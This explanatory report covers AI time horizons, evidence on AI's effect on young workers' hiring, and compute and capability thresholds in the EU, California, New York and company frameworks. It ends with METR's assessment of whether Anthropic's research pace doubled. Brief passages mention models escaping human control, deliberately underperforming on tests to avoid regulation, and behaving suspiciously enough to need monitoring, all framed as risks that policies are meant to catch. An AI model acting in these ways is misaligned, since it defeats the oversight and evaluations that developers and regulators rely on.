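The third was missing context, which Ho illustrated with his own inbox. His reply about a possible job depends on what he wants from his career, and a follow-up on a project depends on a conversation that nobody recorded. A model can write a good email in seconds, but it would need access to much of his life to know what to write. Giving it that access would raise privacy and security problems, and people would have to accept having their conversations recorded.

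Ho also thinks it would be absurd to conclude that an AI able to do every one-second task could do everything, even though any job can in principle be broken down into such tasks. Each second of work depends on what came before, he argues, and it is hard to tell which of thousands of small steps caused a project to fail.

Todd accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion. He argues that most valuable work consists of long, poorly defined projects that require coordination, so an AI limited to hour-long tasks can make a worker only slightly more effective. At horizons of several weeks, AI would become more like a "digital worker" that a manager could direct as she does her staff. Managers could hire hundreds at once and break multi-year projects into pieces that each take a few weeks. Economic effects could therefore stay small while horizons grow from minutes to days, and then increase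 quickly.

When a job's tasks depend on one another, productivity could rise suddenly as AI takes over more of them. If AI does half of a job instantly, the worker can produce at most twice as much. The limit rises to four times as much when AI does three quarters of the job, ten times at 90%, and 100 times at 99%. Small effects today are therefore weak evidence that effects will stay small, as long as AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks.

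The productivity gain from longer time horizons depends largely on whether supervision grows with the length of a task. Suppose a manager works 40 hours a week and spends two hours briefing an agent and checking its work on each four-hour task. She can supervise 80 hours' worth of tasks a week. If a 40-hour task also needs only two hours of her time, she can supervise 800 hours' worth, and the agents function as the digital workers Todd describes. If it needs 20 hours, she can still supervise only 80 hours' worth, so the longer horizon gains her nothing. Anthropic's experience is closer to the second case than Todd's argument requires, since its employees had more to read as their agents produced more, though they may find ways to review less of it.

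Todd expected horizons of several weeks by late 2028, and progress has been faster than that. His doubts have also held up well. He warned that AI might master well-defined projects while still failing at messy ones that depend on context, and that human leaders would then remain a crucial bottleneck. He also worried that training might stop working well on long tasks because they are harder to score.

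Ho's later experiment on his own job fits this outcome. In February 2026 he wrote for Epoch AI that he expected day-long horizons by the end of the year. He tested AI on three tasks from his job, and the dates by which he gave it an even chance of doing each one ranged from late 2027 to early 2029. He still expected to keep his job then, because he would move on to whatever AI did badly. For example, if Claude became better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, they would concentrate on asking good follow-up questions. By November horizons had reached a working week, well beyond his expectation, yet no model had met Epoch's standard for its own staff's work. Ho has been right so far about why long horizons don't automate jobs. Todd's claim is about horizons several times longer than today's, so nobody has been able to test it yet.

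### Employment in 2026

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, employment should have fallen most in the occupations where AI can do the most work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for this pattern in payroll records from the company ADP, which cover millions of US workers up to June 2026. It compares occupations by their exposure to AI and separates workers by age.

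They found no widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Reduced hiring could account for the entire 19% without any dismissals, for example if companies hire three graduates where they used to hire five.

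The comparison also can't show that AI caused the gap. 冷眸 (2026) lists several of the paper's caveats in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The gap narrows after controlling for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. Further adjusting for changes in each firm's overall hiring also makes the results more sensitive to the choice of statistical model. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued in January that AI was probably not the main cause, in response to an earlier version of the paper that put the gap at 16%.

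Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a government household survey to study unemployment from June to August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. They compared recent graduates with those of earlier summers, with older graduates, and with young people without degrees. None of these comparisons showed a significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates. Counting people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job made the rate almost two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

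The two results can both be correct. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment is no higher. A household survey also covers far fewer recent graduates than a payroll company's records do, so it could miss a modest effect. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation's work can be done remotely. Many occupations that can be done remotely are also exposed to AI, so the two factors are hard to separate.

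Evidence from other studies is similarly mixed. TechInformed reports that a March 2026 paper by Anthropic's economists, who measured exposure by what people actually use Claude for, found no systematic rise in unemployment but tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, mentions similar declines in hiring of exposed young workers in the US and the UK. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France found no discernible fall in total employment (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026). In November, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labor market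 is at least part of the explanation.

Interviews with employers give more direct evidence of cause. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes Anthropic's study of 58 companies. Two thirds said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after deploying an agent. All 58 were Anthropic's customers, so they are a less representative group and probably among the companies that AI has changed most.

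At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%. Junior employees often do well-defined tasks that someone else has chosen and will check, which is the work that agents do best. In the June survey, Claude users estimated what share of their work AI could do. Estimates from people with at least 15 years of experience were about ten percentage points lower than those from people in their first year. This difference would explain why any effect appeared first among young workers, but it depends on people's own estimates.

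### Whether horizons predict any of this

None of these employment studies tests whether longer time horizons lead to lower hiring or higher productivity. They compare occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of each occupation's work AI can do or already does. Brookings describes several prominent studies that combine measures of exposure or usage with employment data. METR's horizon can't replace exposure in such a comparison because it is a single number at any given time, the same for accountants and nurses.

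Comparing time horizons with employment over time does not show how one affects the other. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the gap for young workers in the ADP data grew by about a quarter, from 15% to 19%, while the longest horizons grew at least sixfold, from about two hours to 12 or more. Many other things that could affect hiring also increased during that period. Several studies date the start of the decline in young people's hiring to 2022, before any model had a horizon of even ten minutes. AI may have caused that early decline despite its short horizons, perhaps because employers expected it to improve. If something else caused the decline, it probably also accounts for part of the later gap.

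No published study appears to have shown that time horizons predict economic outcomes. A convincing test would need separate horizons for many occupations, measured before the changes in hiring or output they are supposed to predict. Until then, economists can use horizons to set out scenarios, but the results will depend more on the share of work affected, the dependence between tasks and the speed of adoption than on the horizons themselves.

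## What current policy thresholds measure

Governments have set thresholds for AI without waiting for evidence that links time horizons to economic effects. Laws in the European Union, California and New York determine which models they cover mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. The two states also consider the developer's revenue, and the EU can consider a model's number of users and its test results. None of the three laws uses task length, or the economic value of the work a model can do, to decide whether the model is capable enough to regulate. Companies' own safety policies mostly define their thresholds by describing in words what a model can do.

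### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which Recital 111 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The required level of capability therefore rises as the best models improve.

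The compute threshold, by contrast, is a fixed number. The European Commission's *Article 51* (consolidated text, July 2026) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria it must consider: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training computation or its cost, the types of input and output, test results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users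 in the EU have access to it.

These criteria give time horizons a possible role in EU law. In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. A long time horizon would be evidence of autonomy, but no horizon length would decide a designation by itself.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers of less advanced general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets the lower limit for a general-purpose model at 10^23 FLOP, if the model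 can generate language. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which has a safety and security chapter for models with systemic risk.

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

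### California and New York

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it on release and report critical safety incidents. A "large" frontier developer, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

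The law defines catastrophic risk by the amount of harm. A single incident would have to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The $1 billion threshold measures damage, not the economic value of a model's work.

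New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. The original version also had a training-cost threshold of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator, and lets that office add reporting requirements.

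| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations (presumption) | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company size | No minimum | Over $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties | Over $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties |
| Can cover models below the compute line | Yes, by Commission decision | No | No |
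| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

Both states let developers choose their own capability thresholds. A large developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. If a company's framework promised to restrict any model with a time horizon above 100 hours, the state could enforce that promise. The company could also change the threshold, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A company that keeps to a very high threshold complies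 with this part of the law as fully as one that keeps to a low threshold.

### Why legislators chose computation

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives four reasons for basing thresholds on the computation used in training. Models trained with more computation are generally more capable. Developers can estimate the total before training begins. Outsiders such as cloud providers can potentially check it without seeing the company's secrets. And because computation is expensive, a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

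A time horizon is a more direct measure of what a model can do, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, and METR's tests usually take at least one or two weeks after that. The result also depends on the scaffold, the token budget and the choice of tasks, so a developer and a regulator could get different answers from the same model. A time horizon would be hard to defend by the standards in California's law, which instructs officials who review its definitions each year to favor ones that developers can apply early and easily and that outsiders can verify.

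The main weakness of a compute threshold is that the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* cites an Epoch AI estimate that it halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months, but also quotes Epoch researchers calling the evidence "pretty shoddy". Suppose a model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train, well above the threshold in California's and New York's laws. After two halvings, or 9 to 29 months, another company could train an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations and might avoid both laws.

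Newer training methods also weaken the link between training computation and ability. Erben and colleagues point out that reasoning models get part of their ability from the computation they use while answering, which isn't counted as training computation. The same model can therefore complete longer tasks with no additional training when its user pays for more tokens, as AISI found in its cybersecurity tests.

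A fixed threshold can cover too many models as well as too few. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Many would be far behind the leading models and would lack high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, and it made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The consolidated text from July still has the original number.

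These weaknesses matter less if computation is used only to select models for closer examination. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper with the same title as the EU study, recommends using it as an "initial filter" for this reason. A model flagged this way would still need other tests to show whether it is dangerous, and those tests need their own thresholds.

### Thresholds based on scores or users

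The AI Act allows the Commission to add benchmarks to its definition of high-impact capabilities. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests that a regulator could do this by testing models on a varied set of benchmarks and using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combinations of scores that best account for the differences between models. The regulator would then compare each model's weighted score with that of a reference model. A model that scored at least as high would be classified as having high-impact capabilities, and one that did badly on individual benchmarks could skip the rest.

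Their method would cover a model that became very capable through better training data instead of more computation. However, their example uses GPT-4o as the reference, and current models are so far ahead of it that nearly every new one would exceed the threshold. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. Each update could change what a given weighted score means, which is the problem that METR designed time horizons to avoid. A developer could also make its model do badly on purpose to avoid regulation. The study proposes countermeasures, and any threshold based on a time horizon would need them too.

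Another study in the same series proposes giving more weight to a model's reach, or how widely people use it. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* notes that this could bring more providers under the law and require regulators to monitor effects such as bias and misinformation. Reach is useful because a mediocre model that gives millions of people the same bad medical advice can do more harm than a brilliant one with a few hundred users, but reach doesn't measure what a model could do for a single attacker.

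### Research automation at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Companies' frameworks address capability more directly than the laws do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer ...", compared with how they worked in 2024. The framework then requires OpenAI to meet a stricter security standard.

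A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or if it makes possible, for several months in a row, a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks. At this level, the company has to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework also separates AI's effect on research from its ability to do research. One level applies once AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The other applies to a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost as the team. This cost condition is the closest any of these thresholds comes to an economic test of capability. A model that could replace the team only at ten times the cost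 would not qualify, even if a company racing its competitors might be willing to pay that much.

None of these levels specifies a number of hours. OpenAI's factor of five is the only precise figure, and it is hard to measure because nobody has defined a generation of improvement. Time horizons would not show whether a model has reached that factor, because they do not measure how much faster research gets done.

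The companies also rely on judgment when deciding whether a model has reached a level. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI first runs automated tests as proxies for the dangerous ability and chooses in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It can then bring in expert testers and outside evaluators, and it bases its decision on all the evidence. OpenAI accepts that a low score can help rule out a capability but that a high score does not prove the model has it. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so.

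That happened with cyberattacks in 2026, when OpenAI reviewed test results and expert assessments and announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level. Such a rule is cautious, but it also means that a threshold can take effect because the tests have become too easy.

Google used a similar overall assessment for AI research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that some parts of the research process are becoming automated, with people still involved, but that AI is not significantly speeding up the whole process. Automating a few parts is not enough to reach either level in Google's framework, because the levels concern the speed of progress or the work of a whole team.

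There is less outside evidence on self-improvement than on other risks. According to the essay on OpenAI's red line, outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but the system card, OpenAI's published report on the model's abilities and risks, lists no outside evaluators for self-improvement. Google's report has a section on independent testing for each type of misuse, from weapons to manipulation, but none under loss of control, where it discusses AI research. Much of the relevant evidence, such as how staff use agents, is inside the companies, which makes outside checks harder but also more valuable.

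### Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company using task length in a threshold. In October 2024 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it must strengthen its safeguards, and added a checkpoint for models that could independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The checkpoint replaced an older threshold based on whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it more thoroughly and speed up preparations for stricter safeguards, but would not automatically have to apply them.

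Anthropic tested whether a model had reached the checkpoint using the SWE-bench Verified problems that engineers had judged to take more than an hour. The model had to solve more than half of them on average. This test is close to checking whether the model's 50% horizon was long enough, but it doesn't involve fitting a curve.

The test also shows that the same model could pass or fail a "two-to-eight-hour" threshold depending on how the company chose and timed the tasks. SWE-bench Verified lists insiders' times. Given the gap METR found between insiders and contractors, a problem listed at one hour could take a newcomer most of a day or more. Even by the insiders' estimates, most of the problems were probably shorter than two hours or not much longer.

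Models soon passed the checkpoint. METR's time horizon estimates for Anthropic's models rose from about an hour in early 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026. Anthropic had already introduced stricter security with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because of the risk that the model could help someone make biological weapons, so much of what the checkpoint was meant to prompt had happened for another reason. Anthropic's current threshold for AI research is based on how much AI speeds up progress and has no minimum task length.

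The checkpoint was still a reasonable early warning. It described an ability that models did not yet have, in terms outsiders could understand, and required only a closer look once models acquired it. Its weakness was that it stayed useful only briefly. If time horizons double every four months, they grow from two hours to eight in eight months.

### Horizons as supporting evidence

Time horizons now influence policy mostly as background evidence. Fox describes METR's chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review written for governments. That report found that AI capabilities are improving faster than researchers' ability to track them. AISI uses time horizons to tell the British government how fast cyber capabilities are growing.

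Horizons can also help evaluators judge a single model. METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and argued that it was unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or operate out of human control, partly because its horizon was only a little over two hours. Both dangers would require long stretches of difficult work, and a model that fails half of two-hour tasks would probably make a serious mistake before getting far.

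A short time horizon is good evidence that a model does not pose dangers that require long independent work, but a long one does not prove that it can do that work, because real research and real attacks are messier than METR's tasks. As leading models reach horizons of a working week, time horizons are becoming much less useful for ruling out these dangers, and companies need evidence about the dangerous activity itself.

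### Whether task length should trigger a rule

Some critics want to go further and make a time horizon the trigger. The essay on OpenAI's red line proposes that a company halt development when a model's 50% horizon on METR's tests passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. The author chose two months because a good researcher might need that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference would accept. The essay admits that the exact length is arbitrary, but setting a definite number in advance would make it harder for a company to reinterpret the rule later.

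The proposal responds to a problem with OpenAI's Critical level. If research ran five times as fast for six months before the company acted, the company would have made two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace. It would probably have reached dangerous new capabilities before it confirmed that the threshold applied. Time horizons can be extrapolated, so developers and governments could prepare before models reached the trigger. Two months of work is about 334 hours, roughly three doublings from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a leading model would reach that horizon around October 2027, though errors in the horizon estimates could move the date by several months.

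Fox gives another reason to take software horizons seriously. Much of AI research is programming, so agents that can do long programming projects could help build their successors. Few other measures of general capability relate so directly to a risk that companies already try to track.

But a trigger of two months on METR's tasks would correspond to much shorter assignments at work. OpenAI's agents had horizons 10 to 20 times shorter on delegated research tasks than leading models had on METR's suite. If that gap stayed the same, the proposed rule would take effect when agents could complete half of the delegated tasks that take people two to four working days. That might be a sensible time to stop and check, but such agents would be far from able to write conference papers by themselves. Measuring a two-month horizon would also be expensive, because timing four people on a single two-month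 task would take more than half as many hours as all the human attempts in METR's original study.

A more basic objection is that danger depends on what a model can do, and task length is a poor guide to that outside the field where it was measured. OpenAI's High level for biology applies to models that could give useful help to a novice who wants to make a known weapon. The novice could do all the laboratory work and ask the model questions that an expert could answer in minutes. A model with a one-hour horizon might therefore be very dangerous, while one that could spend a month reorganizing a company's accounts might pose far less risk.

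Measuring time horizons for particular dangers would partly answer this objection. A regulator could use a horizon on cyber tasks for cyberattacks and a horizon on research tasks for AI development. However, AISI's longest cyber tasks are already too easy for the best models, so a cyber threshold would need harder tasks.

The success rate matters too. Employers care about success rates of 50% or 80% because failures cost them money, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 5% of the time on tasks of about 1,200 hours, or seven months of work. An attacker who tried 20 similar targets could expect to break into one. The curve may not hold so far beyond the tasks METR has tested, but an agent whose horizon is too short to replace an employee could still cause serious harm.

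A threshold based on economic value would have the same problem to a greater degree. An agent that saves companies billions of dollars by processing invoices adds little to the risk of a catastrophe, while one that helps a small group shut down a hospital network may earn almost nothing. Economic value is a better basis for decisions about taxes, training or support for workers, where the government wants to know how much work AI can replace.

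The arguments support using task length to decide when to investigate a model, and evidence about a specific danger to decide when to restrict or halt it. Anthropic designed its checkpoint this way. A regulator could use training computation to choose which models to test, then examine those with long horizons in software or cybersecurity more closely. A model with a short horizon would still need tests for biological weapons risk, because that danger may not depend on long independent work.

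## A threshold put to the test: AI research at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether it had met its threshold for AI research, which concerns how fast its models improve. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and METR was examining much of the same evidence.

### The wording of the threshold

The threshold is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI doubles the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they previously would have in two.

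The second route covers a danger that the first would not, because research can speed up a great deal while people still do part of it. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking this possibility. The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes.

To decide whether a doubling counts, Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so more chips or staff alone would not be enough. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

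Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing a doubling or by expecting one. A speedup shows up late in benchmark scores, because the research behind a model is already finished when someone tests it. If Anthropic waited for a clear trend in the scores, its knowledge of the pace of its own research could be a generation of models out of date.

Anthropic may continue development after meeting the threshold, whereas OpenAI would have to stop at its Critical level. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports reviewed by outsiders. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them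 on its own.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the public, a US company files a prospectus describing its business and risks. In the first version of its prospectus, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had happened before. It also told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, based on internal estimates and its expectations for its next models.

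According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report that translates parts of the filing, Anthropic added that none of its current models had crossed the threshold. It was considering a policy change to keep people in control of developing its most advanced models. IT之家 notes that skeptics may dismiss such statements as advertising, since a prospectus also promotes the company. But Anthropic included them in its risk warnings, and three days later METR published evidence that pointed the same way.

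### What METR examined

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026, doing the equivalent of two or three people's full-time work. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and records of AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw forecasts for a future model. METR accepted no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

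Some of the scores came from models that Anthropic had never released. To place these on the same timeline as public models, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees gained access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and therefore relied on Anthropic's test results.

The main measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the slope of the AECI from March 2024 to October 2025 with the slope since then. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, the score rises nearly as much in one year as it would have in two years at the earlier rate.

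The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The ratio also depended on the choice of models. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and an earlier estimate by Anthropic, without the newest internal models, was about 1.7.

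Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump in capability in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, could explain the data from public models alone, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased internal models continue the steeper line, which makes a one-time jump less likely.

METR combined the index with its other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Not everyone on the team agreed that a doubling was likely.

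### How much of the speedup came from AI

A steeper slope does not show what caused it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It judged that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though this estimate was subjective and had substantial uncertainty.

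The interviews support a large role for AI in the speedup but don't establish a percentage. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

In informal polls on the company's messaging service, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its 2025 trial, programmers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

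Output figures have a similar limitation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. But much of the extra code may go into experiments that fail, and a finished experiment may still have to wait for a training run.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had the greatest influence on those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

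The redacted material includes forecasts for future models and METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. It also includes METR's reasons for believing that AI was now the main cause of the speedup, so readers cannot check the 80% estimate. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgment more than they ideally should.

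Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than the one it could publish. That is plausible, since METR saw all the evidence before reaching its conclusion. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. The redacted evidence may therefore support a doubling but fall far short of proving it.

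### Why METR measured a pace

A time horizon describes what one model can do, while Anthropic's threshold concerns how quickly successive models improve. Nobody has a reliable way to convert one into the other. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that extrapolates METR's trend, guesses that models would need horizons of about six months, or about 1,000 hours of work, to double the pace of research at AI companies. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled when the best public models had horizons of about 40 hours. The guess was therefore far too high, even if Anthropic's internal models had horizons several times as long as the public ones.

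Researchers can also use the doubling time of horizons to measure pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls METR's horizon his favorite single benchmark for measuring pace, because it measures the programming and research skills agents would need to improve their successors. But METR could not have measured the horizons of Anthropic's unreleased models itself without access to them.

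Published horizons do not show that the pace of progress has doubled since October 2025. If it had doubled since METR's January 2026 estimates of 89 and 109 days per doubling, horizons would now be doubling about every 45 to 55 days, but METR's November figure is about 110 days. This is only weak evidence against a speedup at Anthropic, because the figures come from different task suites and include other developers' models, and a trend fitted over several years can hide a recent change. Still, the case that the pace has doubled depends on the AECI and the redacted evidence, and horizons add little direct support.

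### Cotra's reading

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. The day after the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. METR had found that progress was about twice as fast and that AI was the likely reason, and she reads the policy as requiring these two things.

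She also argues that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger speedup of the researchers. Models improve partly because companies use more computation to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half the progress. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total.

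Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labor and experimental computation matter equally, so tripling the rate of discovery with no extra computation takes nine times as much labor. Allowing for other assumptions, she estimates about four to nine times as much. She then raises the estimate to around ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. For comparison, she describes a researcher who experiences ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

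Cotra's result is close to the 12-fold speedup in the staff polls, but this does not confirm that progress has doubled, because her calculation assumes the doubling and the polls are too unreliable to check it. Her argument does show why Anthropic distinguishes the pace of progress from researchers' productivity. In her model, if researchers became only twice as productive, the pace would increase by much less than a factor of two.

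### Anthropic's narrower position

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

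In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. The two organizations therefore disagreed mostly about how to describe a number very close to the threshold.

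### The baseline and the index

Cotra's reading depends on March 2024 to October 2025 being the right baseline. Under the policy, the baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, but METR notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. A slow baseline makes the later increase look larger.

The late-2025 speedup creates a more serious difficulty. Anthropic was fairly confident that AI was mostly not the cause, although it thought AI had since helped maintain the faster pace. Suppose progress in late 2025 was 1.5 times as fast as before for reasons such as hiring. If that period counts as the fastest sustained progress without AI, meeting the threshold would take three times the earlier pace, at the top of METR's range. A few months may be too short to count as sustained, but counting them could reverse the conclusion about whether the threshold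 was met.

Comparing the average pace of progress in two periods can also understate a speedup that happens gradually. Suppose the pace rose steadily from one unit a month in March 2024 to two in October 2026. The average pace after October 2025 would be only about 1.4 times the average before it, even though the pace doubled overall. If the speedup is sudden, a slow baseline can make it look larger than it is. In its own study of acceleration, Epoch AI compared straight lines and lines with a break against several curves that steepen gradually.

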